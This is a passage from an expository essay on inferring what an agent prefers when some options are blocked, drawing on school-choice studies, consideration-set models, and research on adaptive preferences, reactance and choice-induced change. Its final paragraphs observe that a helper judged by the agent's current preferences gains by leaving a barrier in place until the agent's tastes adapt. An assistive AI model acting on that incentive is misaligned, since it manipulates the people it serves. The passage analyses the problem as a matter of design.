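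An observer can learn what was available by comparing behaviour before and after the surroundings change. Because Scobee and Sastry had recorded people crossing the empty floor, they could tell that the detour was new and had to do with something that had changed. Without those recordings, the curved path could have been a habit. An experimenter can also remove the suspected barrier and watch whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent starts going to A at once, the barrier was probably why it had gone to B. If it keeps going to B, it may prefer B, or it may not have noticed that A is open.

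The observer can also ask. Freedman and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a robot look for choices that make little sense given the assumed choice set, and ask the person what the options were. A shopper can often answer "Did you see the cheaper pack?" more easily than a question about how much they value packaging, and the answer to the first question determines how to interpret the purchase. A program that learns from demonstrations can ask for the example it needs instead of waiting for it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses active learning, in which the learner helps choose its data, to learn constraints on simulated vehicles and a robot arm with seven joints.

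### Schools that applicants leave out

School admissions records show this problem, though researchers can often work out afterwards which options each student had. In many cities, families submit a ranked list of schools and a central procedure assigns the places. These lists don't always reflect preferences. A student with low grades may leave out a selective school because she expects it to reject her, however much she would like to go there. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, call this "skipping the impossible".

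They studied 1,590 students who applied to the 11 public high schools of Paris's southern district in 2013. Each could list up to eight schools. Within the district, the procedure works as if students chose one at a time from the schools that still had places, highest score first. The score is based mainly on grades, with a large bonus for low-income students. A school's cutoff is the lowest score among the students it admitted, so a student could have entered any school whose cutoff was at or below her score.

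At the four most selective schools, almost every student whose score was above the cutoff had listed the school, and the share fell rapidly below it. If this were only because better students liked selective schools more, the share would rise gradually with grades instead of bending at the cutoff. The bend remained when Fack and colleagues controlled for results in a separate national exam that did not count towards the score. Students could have roughly estimated their chances of admission, since the cutoffs were close to the previous year's.

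Fack and colleagues therefore assume only that each student ended up at her favourite among the schools she could have entered. Writing *V* for the value of a school to student *i*, as far as the researcher can predict it, the probability that she ends up at school *s* is

$$P(i \text{ attends } s) = \frac{e^{V_{is}}}{\sum_{s' \in R_i} e^{V_{is'}}}$$

where *R* is the set of schools open to that student. This is renormalising over a reachable set, with a different set for each person, and it brings the choice axiom along with it.

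In an example from the paper, four schools have cutoffs of 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and a student with a score of 0.5 lists the first and third and gets into the third. Someone who takes the list at face value infers that she likes the first best, the third next, and the second and fourth less than either. Under the weaker assumption, the researcher infers only that she prefers the third to the fourth, because the other two would have rejected her and the second may well be her favourite even though she didn't list it.

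In simulations with six schools and lists of up to four, the face-value method gave an average estimate of 0.23 for the school with a true value of 2.50, while the method based on open schools gave 2.53. The estimates from open schools were less precise, varying nearly four times as much from sample to sample. The simulated students behaved as the second method assumes, so it was bound to do well.

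The Paris estimates measure how many extra kilometres a typical student would travel to attend each school instead of School 1, one of the two schools with spare places. The last column combines the open-schools method with the order in which students listed schools.

| School | Students who listed it | Lists at face value | Open schools only | Open schools and list order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 8 | 39% | 1.59 | 4.46 | 4.27 |
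| School 10 | 92% | 7.84 | 7.25 | 6.44 |
| School 11 | 80% | 5.35 | 7.28 | 5.61 |

School 11 had the strongest results and the highest cutoff. At face value it seems much less attractive than School 10, but the open-schools method rates them about equally. This correction is less secure than the one for School 8, because the combined method brings School 11 most of the way back down, with an interval from 4.98 to 7.33, while School 8's estimate rises under both alternatives. But School 8's cutoff excluded only about a quarter of applicants, and 61 per cent left it out, so most of those who left it out could have got in. Some may have done so because they expected a place at a school they liked more, and it would also be a mistake to read their omission as dislike.

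The method works only if a student's set of open schools is unrelated to her unobserved tastes, once the researcher controls for observed characteristics. It would fail if students who especially wanted to attend School 11 worked harder to get in, because the students with School 11 in their sets would then be those who liked it most. The method also reveals little about what students with low admission scores think of selective schools. Fack and colleagues partly address this by using the national exam as a separate measure of ability. Some able students have low admission scores and some weaker students have high ones, so the researchers can compare students of similar ability who had different schools open to them. Their statistical test favours the open-schools assumption over the assumption that students list schools honestly, but only if the rest of the model is right.

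### Noticing and liking

Paris is a favourable case because the cutoffs are on record. Nobody keeps a record of which packs of peanuts a shopper noticed. Economists handle such cases with consideration-set models, in which the observer assigns a probability to each set of options the agent might have had in mind:

$$P(x) = \sum_{C \ni x} P(C) \, P(x \mid C)$$

The sum runs over every choice set that includes option *x*. If the observer is certain of the set, only one term is left, and the formula becomes the ordinary softmax over that set. The school-choice method is this special case, with a separate known set for each student.

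An observer cannot work out the two parts of the formula from sales figures alone. Suppose every shopper notices the flashy pack, half of them also notice the cheap one, and 60 per cent of those who notice both buy the cheap one. The cheap pack then gets 30 per cent of sales. It would get the same share if everyone noticed both packs and only 30 per cent preferred the cheap one. The same sales figures can therefore occur whether or not most shoppers would buy the cheap pack if they noticed it.

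To tell these cases apart, the observer needs something that changes what people notice without changing what they like, such as the pack's position on the shelf. If the shop moves the cheap pack to eye level, so that everyone sees it, its share should double to 60 per cent in the first case and stay at 30 per cent in the second. The comparison fails if shoppers see a prominent position as a sign of quality, because the move would then change what they like as well as what they notice.

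## Taking second best or coming to prefer it

The methods for working out which options were available treat the agent's preference as fixed. That is reasonable for a single blocked trial, but someone whose usual café closes for three months may come to like the café she goes to instead. She then has an adaptive preference, one that changed because an option was out of reach. An observer who sees her at the second café every day can't tell whether she is settling for it or now prefers it.

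### A temporary vector and a new one

When a wall encloses A, the model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gives an agent with θ = (0.9, 0.1) the vector θ̃ = (0, 1) for that trial only. An agent whose tastes have shifted has a new θ, for example (0.3, 0.7), and keeps it in later trials. While the wall stands, both agents go to B every time, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching more blocked trials.

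Taking the wall down will show whether the agent's preference has changed. An agent with the old θ then goes to A nine times in ten, and one with the new θ goes there three times in ten. A trip to A is therefore three times as likely if the preference is unchanged, and a trip to B is seven times as likely if it has changed. An observer who starts at 50 per cent should be 96 per cent sure that the preference is unchanged after three trips to A. Two trips to A and one to B would leave the observer only 56 per cent sure, so a single trip to A is weak evidence.

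An agent may also stay at B when it still prefers A. After three months, the woman may turn left out of her office from habit, which an observer can check by watching where she eats when she sets out from somewhere else. Going back can also cost something, for instance if she has bought a card of prepaid lunches at the second café. With β at 1, an extra cost of 3 units lowers the probability that an agent with the old θ chooses A from 0.90 to 0.31. The new θ predicts almost exactly the same probability, so the observer should wait until the card runs out before concluding that her preference has changed.

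New knowledge is harder to deal with because it does change θ. If she had not tried the second café before the closure, she may have discovered that its soup is better. The closure led her to try it, but she would also have changed her mind if a friend had taken her there. An experimenter can check for this by giving another group of agents several samples of B while A stays open. If they switch to B as often as the agents blocked by the wall, experience of B is enough to explain the change.

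The test can also miss a real change. If she decided the first café was overrated only because she couldn't go there, she may drop that opinion when it reopens and go back. To detect the change, the observer has to ask what she thinks of the first café while it is still closed.

### Sour grapes and character planning

The standard account of adaptive preferences is in Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster uses the fable against utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes does no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

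Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people recognise their limits and deliberately shape their wants to fit. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains that Elster thinks sour grapes undermines people's autonomy and character planning does not. Elster also notes that people in the fox's position usually run down what they can't have, often more than they need to, while planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have and can match their wants exactly to their options.

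With two objects, θ can't show whether A went down or B went up, because the two shares always add to one. A third object helps, provided the choice axiom holds. Suppose θ starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1):

| Change | A | B | C | Odds of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 to 1 |
| A falls to a sixth of its strength | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 to 1 |
| B rises to six times its strength | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 18 to 1 |

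B beats A by 3 to 1 after either change, but only a higher opinion of B alters the odds between B and C.

Colburn doesn't think Elster meant these tendencies as a definition, and finds it hard to extract one from the book. Elster calls sour grapes a "purely causal process", but character planning has causes too. He also says that sour grapes happens behind the agent's back, but so do hunger and tiredness, and nobody thinks a desire for food or sleep is suspect because the person didn't decide to have it.

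Elster's most promising suggestion is that planners are guided by preferences about their own preferences. Colburn tests this with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wishes. If she stopped minding the dishes because of her wish to be obedient, that would count as character planning under Elster's suggestion. Yet she seems more autonomous if she keeps her dislike of the dishes and questions her wish to be obedient.

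Colburn argues that sour grapes involves covert influence, meaning that the agent is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly keep believing that the grapes are sour if he also believed that he thinks so only because they are too high. By contrast, a violinist who injures her hand and trains herself to enjoy teaching can fully explain why she prefers it and still prefer it.

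An observer will find this distinction hard to apply because the fox and the violinist both turn to what is available, and the fox can't report the true reason for its preference. The observer could suggest that reason and see whether the preference survives, but people sometimes reject true explanations out of pride.

### Contentment as evidence of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply the problem to poverty and inequality. Sen argues that people who have been deprived for years often limit their desires to what seems attainable. A government that measured welfare by satisfied desires would conclude that the people who had given up hope needed the least help. He proposes judging welfare by what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well or read. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks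 at a kiln in Kerala for decades and accepted that men there earned more and could move on to better jobs.

A related limitation of the model is that θ doesn't measure how much the agent cares about either object. An agent with θ = (0.1, 0.9) that always gets B may therefore be worse off than it was when it had θ = (0.9, 0.1) and got A.

Other philosophers reply that this argument could discredit too many preferences, since circumstances shape nearly everyone's tastes. Donald Bruckner argues that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the agent's own assessment should decide which ones are. His view supports the violinist's preference, but Friedman's example is a problem for it, because the woman might sincerely approve of her own obedience.

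Serene Khader criticizes only preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably change under better ones. She warns that outsiders often mistake a compromise for an adapted preference. A woman who lets her husband eat first may want more food as much as anyone, but give it up because she depends on his support. In the model's terms, her θ hasn't changed, and her reachable set is small.

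### Liking less and wanting more

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people's opinions of an outcome depend on how likely they think it is. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university. Each person read one of five invented expert forecasts, which ranged from Gore winning with 51 per cent to Bush's 43 per cent, to Bush winning by the same margin. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency would be.

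Republicans rated Bush lower when he seemed likely to lose, and rated Gore higher when he seemed likely to win. Democrats also rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose. They rated Bush higher when he seemed likely to win, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). People with no party affiliation showed neither effect, perhaps because they cared less about the result.

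Kay and colleagues told 203 students that tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of rising or falling. They varied how much the students cared by making the change large or small. Students found a large cut less desirable when it was less likely, and a large rise less undesirable when it was more likely. Their opinions of small changes didn't depend on the odds. In a separate sample, students' ratings of the change's likelihood rose only slightly between the 20 and 50 per cent forecasts, from 4.26 to 4.63 out of 9, but reached 6.00 with the 80 per cent forecast.

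These ratings can reveal a change that would vanish once the option came back. But Kay and colleagues compared groups who had read different forecasts, and nobody had to make a choice. A Republican who lowered his rating of Bush by a point may still have voted for him. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reported three field studies of real changes, including a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, and found that people rationalised the changes more once they took effect.

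People may instead want an option more after losing it because of reactance, the urge to resist losing a freedom. *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975) reports that Brehm and his colleagues repeatedly found this effect with objects people were no longer free to obtain. Economists have recently tried to model it. *Reactance Theory* (2022) treats reactance as a reversal of choice and discusses a 1973 field experiment on how shoppers reacted when Miami-Dade County banned phosphates in laundry products. In *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit* (2025), a shopper who loses access to a good phosphate detergent may choose a less good one from a neighbouring county.

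Suppose C resembles A, and the agent normally prefers B to C. After a ban on A, reactance could make the agent choose C over B. Ordinary substitution can produce the same result, as it did in the nested logit example when C was nearly a copy of A. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by comparing agents who used to have A with agents who have never been allowed it. Both groups need to see A, because seeing an option can itself affect choices. Substitution predicts the same split between B and C in both groups, while reactance predicts more choices of C among the agents who lost A.

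People can also want an option more but like it less after missing out on it. In Litt, Khan and Shiv's *Lusting while loathing* (2010), people who had missed a prize would pay more for it than the winners would, but were more likely to trade it away once they got it. In a second experiment, people who missed an expected reward chose a similar item more often but judged it more harshly.

This is a problem for the barrier-removal test, because θ records only what the agent goes for. If the agent heads straight back to A, it may have kept its old preference, or it may want A mainly because it lost access to it. The observer should therefore keep watching, since an agent with the old θ will go on choosing A about nine times in ten, while one that wanted A only because of the wall should lose interest after a few visits.

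Whether people disparage a lost option or crave it may depend on how final the loss seems. Someone who still hopes to get the option has a reason to keep wanting it. Rationalisation increases once a ban takes effect, which fits this idea, but Kay and colleagues found that people adjusted their ratings while the outcome was still uncertain, so finality can't be the whole explanation.

People can also give up on A without thinking any less of it. In three studies published in 2003, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues asked people how easily they abandon goals they can't reach and how readily they take up new ones. People who found these things easier generally reported greater well-being. The results are correlations between self-reports, so happier people may find it easier to start again. The difference between giving up on A and thinking less of it matters to an observer, because someone who has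 stopped trying for A might still choose it if it became available.

### Changes that were there all along

Choosing B might itself make an agent like B more. Much of the evidence for this comes from free-choice experiments, which Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. Psychologists call the sum of these movements "spread" and traditionally took it as evidence that people talk themselves into liking what they chose.

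Chen and Risen argue in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone ranks one art print seventh and another ninth, then chooses the ninth. Nobody can rank 15 prints perfectly, and her choice suggests that she already liked the ninth more than her ranking showed, so it will probably move up when she ranks the prints again. By sorting people by what they chose, the researchers had also sorted them by preferences they already had.

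Chen and Risen give a simpler example with three fruits that someone has rated equally. She chooses an apple over a banana, and then has to choose between the banana and a cherry. Even if her preferences are stable, we should expect her to pick the banana only about a third of the time, rather than half the time as the equal ratings might suggest. Three of the six possible rankings put the apple above the banana, and the cherry beats the banana in two of those three.

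A 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom used this design with four-year-olds. The children picked the option they had earlier rejected 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for children who had made no earlier choice. Egan and colleagues took this as a change in preference, but 37 per cent is close to what we would expect if the children's preferences had stayed the same.

To measure the problem, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank 15 prints twice and choose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice after the first ranking, and half after the second. The average spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, where the choice came too late to have caused it. The difference was not statistically significant.

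These participants had little chance of receiving the print they chose, so they may have felt no need to justify the choice. To address this, Chen and Risen promised another 100 people the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose last (p = .06), so choosing may have caused about half of the spread in the first group.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi's *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) showed that the theorem behind the objection is wrong as stated, but partly recovered it. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, because the people who chose last showed spread anyway. Later research suggests that the objection was right about the method but that choosing does change preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021) combined 43 studies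 that avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.32 to 0.49, and there was no sign that publication bias explained it.

If a wall leaves only B, there is no sorting problem, because every agent goes to B whether or not it already liked B. If an experimenter blocks A for a random half of the agents and these agents later like B more than the others do, their earlier preferences can't explain the difference. The sorting problem returns when C is also open, because agents who pick B over C probably liked B more already. Finding that they like B afterwards is therefore not evidence of a change.

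### Restoring A or supplying B

Suppose the observer's job is to serve the agent's preferences, and it can either reopen A or make B easier to get. The better choice depends on why the agent has been going to B:

| Why the agent goes to B | Better help | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It still prefers A but can't reach it | Restore A | Taking regular trips to B for contentment |
| It tried B and found it better | Supply B | Relying on choices from before the wall |
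| It thinks less of A because it can't have A | Restore A and let it choose | Using its low opinion of A to justify the wall |
| It deliberately gave up wanting A | Supply B | Tempting it back to A |

If the observer can reopen A without taking B away, it usually doesn't need to know which row applies, because the agent can choose for itself. The last row is an exception, since someone who has worked hard to stop smoking gains nothing from a packet of cigarettes on her desk. If reopening A permanently is expensive, the observer can first reopen it for a trial period, in case the agent wants A only because it lost it.

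How the observer offers B may also matter. Schumpe and Leander suggest that people react less against losing an option if they have other ways to meet the needs it served, especially their need for autonomy. People may therefore accept a choice of several other cafés more readily than a voucher for one that somebody else picked.

An observer that measures its success by the agent's current preferences has a reason to leave the wall up. With θ = (0.9, 0.1), supplying only B gives the agent its chosen goal one time in ten. If the wall stays until θ becomes (0.3, 0.7), the same supply succeeds seven times in ten, even though the observer has done nothing more to help. The observer could remove this incentive by using the θ from before the wall, but it would then overrule an agent that has discovered it likes B or has deliberately given up A. To treat these agents differently, the observer has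 to find out why θ changed, which it can rarely do from their choices alone.
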